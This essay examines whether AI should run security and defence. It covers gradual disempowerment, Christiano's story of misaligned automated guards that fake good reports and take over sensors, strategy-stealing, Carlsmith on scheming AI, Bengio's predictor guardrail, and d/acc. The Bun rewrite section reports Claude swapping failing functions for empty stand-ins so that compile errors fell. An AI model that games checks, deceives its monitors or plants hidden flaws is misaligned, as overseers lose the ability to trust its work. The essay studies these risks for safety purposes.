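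A country can't escape this trap alone, but two rivals that withdrew AI from their forces together could both remain as safe from each other as before. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a similar deal to halt dangerous AI development, arguing that nobody could verify it and each side would fear the other's secret work. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Deterrence might stop one country from racing ahead, but it would do little about the slow spread of AI through everyday defence.

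### Guards that watch other guards

So far, people have known roughly what their defences do but have been unable to remove them safely. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a later stage at which people no longer know what their defences do. He says AI systems may know their fields far better than any person, think very quickly and exist in great numbers. Today, people who put an AI system to work often have to understand both the system and the job well, but AI may take over the task of putting AI systems to work too.

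Christiano followed this through in a 2021 short story in which automated factories, investors and armies make almost everyone richer. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to their owners, so every city needs automated defences. New rules then make attacks traceable, through cameras and record-keeping that AI systems run and people don't really understand. People judge all this by results. Nobody is dying, and the war games show that their cities are safe.

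One failure along the way happens in a war game, where the drones let the enemy take a city and rely on corrupted communications to make everything look fine from outside. People respond sensibly by adding satellites, auditing the auditors and penalising any deception that comes to light later. These fixes work, but each adds machinery that people can't understand. For a while people could still shut everything down, though a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Finally the machines take control of the sensors, so the reports stay good forever even though the people are dead or powerless.

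Christiano has explained that every machine in the story is misaligned, which is a strong assumption. In training, the machines learned to make things look good to human judges, even careful ones with plenty of help, and they keep doing so when things are not actually good. The story is not about helpful machines whose interactions go wrong. Christiano also said that the story made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so it was never his central forecast.

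For that reason, Christiano's story can't show that using well-aligned defenders would make people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues do make that bolder claim, because they think society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. Christiano's story is better evidence for the practical worry that an organisation that rewards its defenders for the absence of bad reports may get defenders that are good at preventing reports.

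### What honest advisers could do

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the premise that competition continues even when the competitors can see where it leads. Leaders who had solved alignment could have superintelligent advisers warn them that they were about to lose power, even if they couldn't follow what was happening themselves. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements. The essay's guess is that everyone losing control after alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

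Duvenaud answers with a historical case in which foresight and a strong starting position weren't enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth. But they lost ground to other people, who still needed workers, so the case shows how one group can lose its position but is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument against people continuing to collect a share of a machine economy indefinitely.

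*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself contains a stronger reply, in a passage that tries to make the best case for the other side. Leaders may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may not offer truthful AI if it makes them look bad. Hundreds of people might need to agree. The problem most relevant to defence is that agreements are hard to check. Suppose two countries want to limit their automated forces and each asks its own AI to verify the other's. To rule out hidden instructions, the AI would have to inspect the other side's training data and code. Neither country will show these to a foreign AI it hasn't verified, because that AI might pass on secrets. An honest adviser could therefore tell both governments where they were heading, but not whether the other side would keep its word.

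The essay's author found this case more convincing than expected but still doubts that the threat is large, partly because people who work at AI companies would want truthful models for themselves.

In Christiano's story, the warnings fail because people can't tell which ones are true. They train AI watchdogs to raise the alarm, and the watchdogs can always find something frightening. When a reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't expose the final plot and collect a reward, Christiano replied that the plot would have to involve things people couldn't grasp even when someone pointed them out. He called this one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

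Even an adviser that people trusted and understood would have to warn them in time. Before the hospital closed its night shift, an honest agent could have told the managers that they would soon be unable to switch it off, and they might have kept the shift. A year later the same warning would still have been true, but the managers would have needed six months to act on it.

Duvenaud puts the chance of humanity losing much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, a personal estimate that covers far more than defence. In the future he thinks most likely, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when people either fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover. If he is right, an automated defence that had worked well for years would offer little reassurance, because people might discover that a new version was misaligned only after they could no longer do without it.

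## The case for defences that need no delegated judgement

Some people would rather arrange networks, buildings and institutions so that most attacks fail without anybody deciding anything. An organisation protected in this way could switch off its AI without leaving itself exposed. Supporters and critics of automated defence, by contrast, both assume that something has to make decisions during an attack, and they disagree about whether people can safely leave those decisions to AI.

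### Worms outran people long ago

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) makes the case for defending computer networks without delegated judgement. Marcus Hutchins is the security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next and encrypted victims' files. He rejects security companies' claims that AI is now bringing attackers up to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

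In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in less than a day. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about nine in 27 seconds, the time of the fastest breakout CrowdStrike has recorded, and a million in under three minutes. No analyst could have approved a response in time. The machines that escaped either lacked the flaw or were out of the worm's reach, and neither protection depended on how quickly anyone reacted.

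WannaCry reached somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because Hutchins triggered a kill switch in the worm. A person's reaction did a great deal of good there, but only because the attackers had left a way to stop the worm, which defenders can't plan on.

Hutchins also thinks most criminals have had little use for generative AI so far. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, and a criminal who wants a good tool can buy one from other criminals. He points out that PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, was a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

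This part of Hutchins's argument is weaker. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post written in reply, accepts his conclusions but not his evidence. Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its figure for AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same data. His view of what criminals do rests on private access that nobody else can check. The post also describes an amateur in Addis Ababa who broke into at least fourteen companies with commercially available AI tools, typing instructions as simple as "recon this".

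A worm also tries the same thing everywhere, whereas an AI attacker can change its approach. In Computertrends' interview *John Hultquist, Google*, Hultquist describes a Chinese attacker whose AI tool mapped a network and kept trying different methods, choosing each step based on the last. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* rates AI agents as sometimes better than elite human hackers. The history of worms therefore shows that speed alone doesn't force defenders to use AI. It is weaker evidence about attackers that are both fast and inventive, since they may find the one gap in a barrier that would have stopped Slammer.

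The recommendations don't depend much on who is right about this. Steve Wallin of IBM, interviewed in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), thinks AI has made attacks faster and more numerous. He concludes that organisations need proactive security and better ways to recover, which is close to what Hutchins recommends for the opposite reason.

### Barriers that work at night

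According to flyingpenguin, Hutchins recommends Credential Guard, LAPS, segmentation, automatic quarantine and credential rotation. All of them predate the current alarm about AI, and most make it harder for an intruder to move between machines.

Suppose an intruder takes over a receptionist's computer at the hypothetical hospital. The computer may hold login details for someone with more authority, perhaps a technician who repaired it last week. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps these details in an isolated virtual machine that malware can't access, as Syfuhs and Granito (2019) of Microsoft explain. The intruder might instead look for the computer's local administrator password. Microsoft warns that organisations often set the same one on every machine during installation, so anyone who learns it controls them all. Microsoft's Local Admin Password Solution (LAPS) manages these passwords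 so that machines no longer share one.

Segmentation puts the drug pumps on a part of the network that the receptionist's computer can't reach. Credential rotation means changing passwords and keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

These measures lengthen the breakout time instead of speeding up the response. If an intruder needs ten hours rather than 29 minutes to reach a second machine, an analyst who arrives at seven in the morning can still contain the attack. Nobody has to judge at three in the morning whether an intruder controls the computer in room 14, because that computer can't reach the pumps either way.

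Automatic quarantine is a less clear example, because it acts on a particular machine before anyone has looked at that machine. If it follows a fixed rule, such as isolating any computer that contacts more than fifty others in a minute, a person has still decided what counts as a threat. But the rule could cut off an uncompromised machine, and an intruder who learns the threshold can stay below it. Some attacks also leave traces too noisy for any threshold to work, as in one of the BlueSTAR tests. An organisation that relies more on quarantine will be more tempted to let a model decide which machines to isolate.

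Slowing an intruder's movement also does nothing against one who doesn't need to move, as in the five-minute data theft. A fixed limit on downloads could have helped there. Suppose a hospital lets no account download more than 200 patient records an hour. The limit applies to thieves and honest doctors alike, so a researcher who needs 5,000 records has to ask for an exception.

Organisations also have to keep such limits after they stop seeming necessary. The banks in the imaginary country relaxed theirs, which was a major reason they couldn't switch off the fraud agent later.

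### Protection whoever is in charge

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc in 2023, wants similar protection against pandemics and propaganda as well as hackers. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says people should build technology that keeps them safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An AI defender that protects people only while it stays loyal fails this test. So does a government that protects people by watching all of them, because a central authority may itself be the source of the danger. One of Buterin's examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

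He thinks an AI trying to take over the world would have three main routes. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He wants a defence against each.

His biological defence scenario is set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, and most buildings filter their air. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and medical facilities can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The outbreak dies out within two months.

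Modest measures can together make an outbreak shrink. Suppose that each infected person would infect 2.5 others in ordinary air but 1.4 in filtered air. If 60% of people also halve the number they infect, the average becomes 1.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.98, so each generation of cases is slightly smaller than the last. The filters work as well on an AI-designed virus as on a natural one, and no authority has to identify who released it. These numbers are invented, and a virus that spread more easily would need better filters or more cooperation.

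As information defences, Buterin points to prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts. These seem the least secure of his defences because a correction, unlike an air filter, works only if people judge it sensibly, and a persuasive AI would attack that judgement.

Buterin also wants companies to build AI as a tool that responds to its user rather than as a highly autonomous agent. He compares such tools to "mecha suits for the human mind". The hospital's agent began as such a tool and stopped being one when the managers dropped the approval step, which a preference for tools wouldn't have prevented.

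His remedy is legal liability. Users would pay for the damage their AI does, which should make them wary of giving it too much freedom. Companies that develop or supply AI could also be liable, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making organisations liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. The hospital would then have a financial reason to secure its network before an attack.

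A liability rule might not produce the defences Buterin prefers, because it rewards whatever prevents damage most cheaply. For a hospital with old equipment, that could be an AI agent with wide powers. Lawmakers would have to give some credit for barriers that keep working without AI, or the rule might speed up the delegation he wants to avoid.

Many of these defences also lack an obvious source of funding, since nobody can charge for clean air in a public square. Buterin's "deep funding" scheme for shared projects does use AI judgement. Human jurors compare a small random sample of projects, competing AI models supply the remaining comparisons, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. No single model decides, and people keep checking all of them against their own answers. Waiting a month for the jury does little harm to a funding decision, but a decision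 about an intruder can't wait that long.

### Building a defence and running one

AI can help with defence without making decisions during an attack, by building a defence that people then test and put into use. It can also run a defence, deciding what to do as events unfold. People can switch off an AI that built their defence and keep the defence, but if they switch off one that runs it, the protection stops or starts to go out of date.

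Microsoft sells a defence called "predictive shielding", in which software predicts where an intruder will go next and tightens security there just in time. Credential Guard also protects logins, but it is always on, so it needs no prediction. Predictive shielding may cause less inconvenience because it restricts people only when it predicts an attack, but it relies on software to judge when and where to act.

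Some systems use AI both to build defences and to run them. In ynet's *"Attack Factories" Instead of Hackers*, David Weston of Microsoft describes three groups of AI agents. Red agents attack a customer's network to find weaknesses, blue agents investigate alerts, and green agents fix what the others find, by changing live systems or writing new detection rules. Weston wants people to stay at the centre of the decisions. If an analyst reads each new detection rule before it takes effect, AI is only building the defence, but if the green agents rewrite the rules every hour and nobody reads them, AI is running it, even though each rule stays the same between rewrites.

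People need to be able to check what AI has built before they rely on it, and sometimes that means checking a very large amount of work.

### What one engineer checked

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory can crash a program, and attackers can exploit some of them to take control of it. In Rust, another language, the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of these mistakes.

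In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at customer prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was also advertising his employer's product.

He began by spending three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. Another copy made the corrections. The code then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Finally, Claude worked on the failures in Bun's existing test suite until all of the roughly 60,000 tests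 passed on every platform.

Sumner says he read many of the outputs, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code beside the old. He can't have read all of it carefully, because the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour and 40 hours a week, one person would need about fifty weeks to read them.

Sumner mostly supervised the process, and this caught some serious problems. When he told Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to explain its workarounds. Someone who looked only at the number of remaining errors would have seen it fall and thought the work was going well. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

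Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in Bun's old code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" new code. It's a fair question, though he isn't a neutral judge either, since Bun was a prominent user of Zig.

The Rust compiler catches many of the memory mistakes that the tests used to miss. But about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks, often because the code has to work with libraries in other languages. The compiler and the tests also missed some other mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation from Zig and broke because of it. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in every version of the Zig program but was left out of the released version of the Rust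 program. The team has fixed all 19.

Bun has done well in use since then. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June, which puts the new code on millions of devices. Willison (2026) confirmed from his own copy that Claude Code uses it. The team also tests parts of Bun with random inputs around the clock. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed because there were few enough to read.

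Ordinary use doesn't reveal whether an AI has hidden something in the code. A misaligned model could plant a flaw that appears only with one rare input, and the tests would probably never try it. The AI reviewers offer limited reassurance because they were copies of the model that wrote the code and might share its faults. The compiler and the old test suite are better evidence because neither came from that model. Nothing suggests that Claude planted a flaw in Bun, but people who use AI to build their defences because they don't trust it to run them have to consider that it could plant one.

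An AI can write a machine-checkable proof that a program always meets a written specification, and a checker much smaller and simpler than the AI can then verify every step. The AI doesn't have to be honest, because a false step fails the check. Buterin counts such proofs among the technologies making much better cyber security possible.

But people still have to get the specification right. Suppose engineers prove that a pump never delivers more than 10 millilitres in an hour by its own clock. If an intruder can reset the clock, the pump may deliver 10 millilitres every minute and the proof will still be correct. Somebody has to use judgement to notice that the specification depends on the clock being right, but they can do so before the pump reaches a patient, and a page of specification is far easier to read than a million lines of code.

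Software also changes after people have tested it. Two days after Sumner accepted the translation, Liu (2026) worried about an engineer having to fix a strange failure at three in the morning in a system that nobody has ever understood. Sumner replies that the new code follows the old so closely that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new. That is a good answer for Bun, because people wrote much of the original, but it wouldn't help with a program that AI wrote from scratch.

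People could therefore come to depend on AI to maintain their defences even if it never runs them. Kelley mentions that a bot, RoboBun, has become Bun's largest contributor. This dependence is milder than the hospital's, because if the bot disappeared, Bun would keep working and its maintainers would have time to relearn the code, although new flaws would accumulate in the meantime.

### Old systems and short timelines

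Securing an existing hospital is much harder than building a secure one. An administrator who turns on Credential Guard may find that an old scanner can no longer log in. According to Redmond Magazine's *Why Modern Windows Credential Security Requires a New Defender Mindset* (2026), organisations are most shocked by how much of their equipment still relies on login methods that the feature blocks. The hospital then has to replace the scanner, isolate it, or leave the protection off. An AI agent that watches the existing network may look like the only option that doesn't need a new scanner.

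Hultquist expects new software to be the most secure that companies have ever released, because AI will check it first. But companies now also have to repair their old software before attackers use AI to find its flaws, which adds to the backlog of patches waiting for someone to review them. He also says that about 30% of incidents start with an exploit, an attack on a flaw in software. Perfect code would not prevent the rest, which include those that start with tricking an employee into handing over a password.

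AI can shorten the repair work, as it did when Bun was translated to Rust. But in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what others would need to repeat it: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The oldest systems need the work most but are the least likely to meet these conditions. The hospital's scanner, for example, may run on software whose developers retired years ago and left no tests.

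Organisations can still use network segmentation to isolate equipment they can't repair. If the scanner can exchange data with only one computer, an intruder has to take over that computer first. Segmentation is cheaper than a new scanner and faster than a rewrite, which makes it the most useful item on Hutchins's list for a hospital with little time. The case against delegation is also strongest here, because a hospital that hasn't separated its pumps from its office computers has little basis for claiming that it needs AI to defend the pumps.

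Short timelines are a greater problem for d/acc as a whole, and Buterin found this criticism of his 2023 essay especially convincing. If AI as capable as people is three years away, and superintelligence another three, the world doesn't have decades to install air filters and replace insecure software, so people would also have to slow the threat.

### Buying time

Buterin would start with liability. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

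He suggests building a lock into the chips of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's hardware running while stopping another's. Consumer laptops wouldn't have the lock. Until an emergency, the scheme would require little of developers beyond connecting to the internet once a week.

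A halt could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. If the cut stopped progress completely, which is a generous assumption, defenders would have a year to repair their systems while attackers' models did not improve.

Buterin himself explains why rivals might not cooperate. Arguing against slowing technology in general, he says that whoever cheats most, in ways they can plausibly deny, will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as with nuclear non-proliferation. The hardware lock is meant to make cheating harder, because inspectors could check chips at random. Such checks are more practical than verifying that a country has no secret research, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought impossible.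 But a country that can make its own advanced chips could leave out the lock and hide some of them. Armed forces would have the strongest reasons to do so, and Buterin thinks they are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

He prefers equal limits to a plan he attributes to Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States races ahead and then essentially forces China to accept limits. He distrusts central control, but equal limits would still give the signing bodies enormous power. Since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. This makes it easier to stop AI in an emergency, but each body could also threaten to refuse as leverage in any other dispute.

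The cut would also stop most AI that defends people. Because the lock can't exempt armies, it can't exempt hospitals either. If the hospital's agent ran in a large data centre, the hospital would probably lose its night defence when the signatures stopped. Attackers could carry on with laptops or with older hardware that has no lock. A government that had let its hospitals and banks come to depend on AI might therefore be unable to use the pause when it needed it. Barriers that work without AI would make a pause easier to withstand, and countries would need many of them in place before it began.

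Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, where the lock would not apply. Unless the old scanners were behind barriers and the insecure software had been replaced by then, defenders would face the same threat and have no way to delay it again.

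## The case for handing defence to AI systems that can be trusted

Some people expect hostile AI systems to arrive before secure software and air filters are everywhere, and to be too capable for people to fight without AI of their own. They would rely on AI defenders permanently, and they think people could still keep the control that matters. In their view, people would be like a saver whose pension fund makes every investment for her. She still owns the money and can move it if the fund serves her badly.

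### Copying the attacker

Christiano, who wrote the story about automated guards, made one of the main arguments for this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99% of the total.

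Handing defence to trusted AI systems works only if a group of people can match whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources might do to gain long-run influence, which is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, but both players can't win.

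People's AI systems would do the copying for them, following an instruction as broad as making money for the group while keeping the group in charge of that money. People would keep "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they decide they want.

Suppose people control 90% of the world's wealth and a hostile AI controls 10%, and the AI doubles its wealth every year. If people's AI systems also double theirs, the split stays at 90 to 10. But if waiting for human approval means that people's wealth multiplies by only 1.8 each year, their share falls to 76% after ten years and 52% after twenty. This is an argument for deep delegation, because the loss from even a modest delay compounds.

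It also requires people to accept decisions they can't understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and gives reasons nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

### When copying fails

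Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail and considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If people can build clever AI but can't make it pursue their goals, they have no AI to do the copying for them.

Several of the other failures would remain even if people solved alignment, and they matter especially in defence. People need clean air, food and water, while a hostile AI may need none of these, so it could threaten to release a plague and people's AI systems couldn't make the same threat in return. Machines have their own weaknesses, such as needing electricity and spare parts, but people depend on electricity too.

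People are also open to persuasion. An aligned AI takes its goals from its owners, so an attacker who can't defeat the AI may be able to change what the owners want. Owners could protect themselves by speaking only to people they trust, though few would want to live that way.

Even having the same weapon as a hostile AI may not help people. In a hypothetical game, each side has a weapon that gives its user a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. People choose first whether to use theirs, wait or surrender. If they wait, the AI gets the same choice, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth 3 points to either side. Any other result is worth 0 to the AI, but for people, living under the AI is worth 2 points and dying is worth 0.

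| People's choice | What follows | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon | They win, or everyone dies | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Wait | The AI uses its weapon, because 0.6 × 3 beats 0.5 × 3 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | The AI wins | 2 |

People do best by surrendering to the AI, even though they have the same weapon and move first. The AI gets its way because it doesn't mind risking everyone's death. If people thought life under the AI was as bad as dying, they would do best to use the weapon.

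A surprise attack is also hard to copy. To match it, people would have to destroy the hostile AI first, which requires knowing that it exists. And some people will use their resources to live well instead of competing, or hand them to an AI that turns out to be unaligned.

Strategy-stealing is therefore more convincing for economic competition than for war. Buterin's defences would make it more convincing for war too, because a threat to release a plague is much less effective against people who have filtered air and can get vaccines quickly.

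### Before the AI could take over

Strategy-stealing assumes that people already have aligned AI. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses more on how they could get it. He wants people to use AI labour to get better at making AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back its development when necessary. AI could do alignment research, write provably secure code, watch for rogue systems or help rivals negotiate. Each improvement would let people use more capable AI safely, and that AI could then help with the next improvement.

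But AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Carlsmith wants safety work either to outpace this development or to give people the means to restrain it. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety work and the means of restraint, but could not realistically disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. In the sweet spot, people can survive having trusted the wrong AI. He calls the stage beyond it the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to.

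An AI could enter the spicy zone without becoming more capable. If a country put its existing AI in charge of its missiles, power grid and communications, the AI would gain new options. Automated defence can therefore shrink the sweet spot it is supposed to exploit. Carlsmith accepts that AI might play a role in the armed forces that enforce limits on AI development, but calls this one of the scariest uses of his strategy.

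He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to be useful. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, AI that seeks power may sabotage that work in particular, and any AI capable enough to help may already be capable of taking over. Some critics conclude that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI can safely help. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, have favoured enhancing human intelligence first.

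Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, answers that people don't need to align a superintelligence to get started. They need AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier, and it can help with the rest. (What happens when AI does this research is a matter for the evidence on oversight.)

Before relying on such an AI, people would have to check its work, the process that produced the work, or both. Checking the work is easiest when they can test it, as with a software patch, or verify it formally, as with a mathematical proof. It is hardest with conceptual research, where people can only think about whether an argument is right. For that research, they would need more evidence about the AI itself, especially about whether it is scheming, meaning hiding its aims to gain power. Carlsmith thinks they might use AI that isn't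 built to pursue long-term goals, find ways to detect and prevent scheming, or limit a possible schemer to work they can check very thoroughly. He regards the last option as dangerous and at best temporary.

Cyber security does fairly well on this test, and he is less worried about judging AI's work there than in alignment research. But the test works better for a patch than for a decision made during an attack. If an agent isolates a machine and no further damage follows, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

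Carlsmith also distinguishes relying on AI researchers from a full "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful part in ensuring the research is safe or good. Before that point, AI could do all the research while people evaluated it and stepped in only when they found a problem. These people would be on the loop, like the hospital's analysts after the managers dropped the approval step, and they would need a way to stay attentive.

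### Tools and a promised share

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends tools that require less trust, because most of them would advise people or help them make agreements. The research group wants people to speed up the development of AI that forecasts dangers, checks facts, finds acceptable deals or screens for new pathogens. Having a defence even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrives before the threat it is meant to stop.

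People can delegate analysis to an AI system and keep the decision themselves, and they can often test the analysis before relying on it. If a forecasting system gives 200 events a 70% chance each, about 140 of them should happen. A good record on elections and harvests would be weaker evidence about its forecasts of an unprecedented attack, but it would still be a better reason to trust the system than the fact that it sounds sensible.

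Forethought also suggests AI arms inspectors that wouldn't leak what they saw. This might help two countries that want to limit their automated forces but won't show their secrets to each other's AI. They could build an inspector together, run it on a sealed computer and let out only a yes or a no, which would reveal very little secret information. Each country would still have to make sure that the other hadn't rigged the answer.

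Some of Forethought's tools would go further. The group says that sufficiently robust AI could enforce parts of a treaty, but warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could also help extortionists make credible threats, or let humanity lock in a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

All this work needs AI labour that companies could otherwise sell to customers or use to build better models. One proposal is for developers to pledge a share of this labour to defence, so that the amount grows with their total. A company with the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers that pledges 20% provides 200, and if its AI labour grows a hundredfold, it provides 20,000 without a new decision. The company could write the pledge into its charter or let a body devoted to safety control the share, and rivals could make the same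 pledge together so that none fell behind the others.

If a company promises to devote AI labour to defence, someone outside the company would have to verify that it did so and that the work counted as defence. Whether work counts as defence is often debatable, because a system that finds flaws in software can also help attackers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, so a pledge that only the company can enforce offers little assurance.

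### A guardrail without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, doubts that people should trust AI agents at all. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that cannot act on its own (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the design "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain and predict events without trying to cause them.

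One of its uses would be as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that an action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. People would decide how much risk to accept, and the guardrail could refer unclear cases to them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a system might avoid acquiring goals. Its core, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true given everything in its training data. The data distinguishes "someone claimed that X" from "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it has no incentive to give an answer that changes events.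 Separate, auditable code handles any actions, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

Part of the argument for safety is that a Predictor could cause serious harm despite its own guardrail only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But the errors may not be independent, because a single cause, such as a hidden goal, could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues try to rule this out by designing the training so that nothing in it favours such a cause. They prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor.

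The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse an honest Predictor. It also doesn't show that an agent is safe just because it contains a Predictor. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished method. The design it argues for has not yet been shown to protect a real institution, such as a hospital or an army.

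One detail of the new design matters a great deal in defence. The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, using the logarithm of the odds of harm, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. It blocks an action if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the hospital's agent wants to isolate a machine that controls a drug pump, and that the threshold is 1:

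| Situation | Chance of harm if it isolates | Chance of harm if it does nothing | Difference in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a false alarm | 2% | 0.5% | 1.40 | Blocked |
| Probably an intruder | 2% | 5% | −0.95 | Allowed |

A guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would prevent the isolation in both cases, including the one where isolation makes patients safer. Blocking an action during an attack can therefore harm people too.

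People still control the definition of harm, the threshold and the code around the Predictor. They delegate the estimates, and when the agent acts in seconds, nobody reviews an estimate before the agent uses it. The hospital would therefore have to verify beforehand that the estimates are accurate. It could do this for common events. But to be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 actions, it would need to observe about 30,000 actions without a disaster, and those actions would have to resemble the ones an attacker would provoke.

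Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with $30 million and a team of over a dozen. He hoped to show that the method works so that governments, donors or AI companies would pay to train the guardrail at full scale.

Bengio is increasingly confident in the method but says that even a safe one could do harm in the wrong hands, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, as he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. That would also make it easier for the guardrail to catch up.

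### A representative for each person

If a company or government gives the instructions, all these defenders could protect people well and still leave most of them with no say. Kulveit and colleagues think that safe AI systems can still disempower people. One possible remedy they list is AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition that is replacing people.

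In the imaginary country whose banks share one fraud agent, each customer might have such a delegate. If the agent froze an immigrant's account, her delegate could demand the reason, send proof that the payment was rent and appeal, all within a minute. Thousands of delegates could compare cases and discover that the agent was freezing immigrants' accounts far more often than other customers'. The regulator would then learn of the problem much sooner from the people affected.

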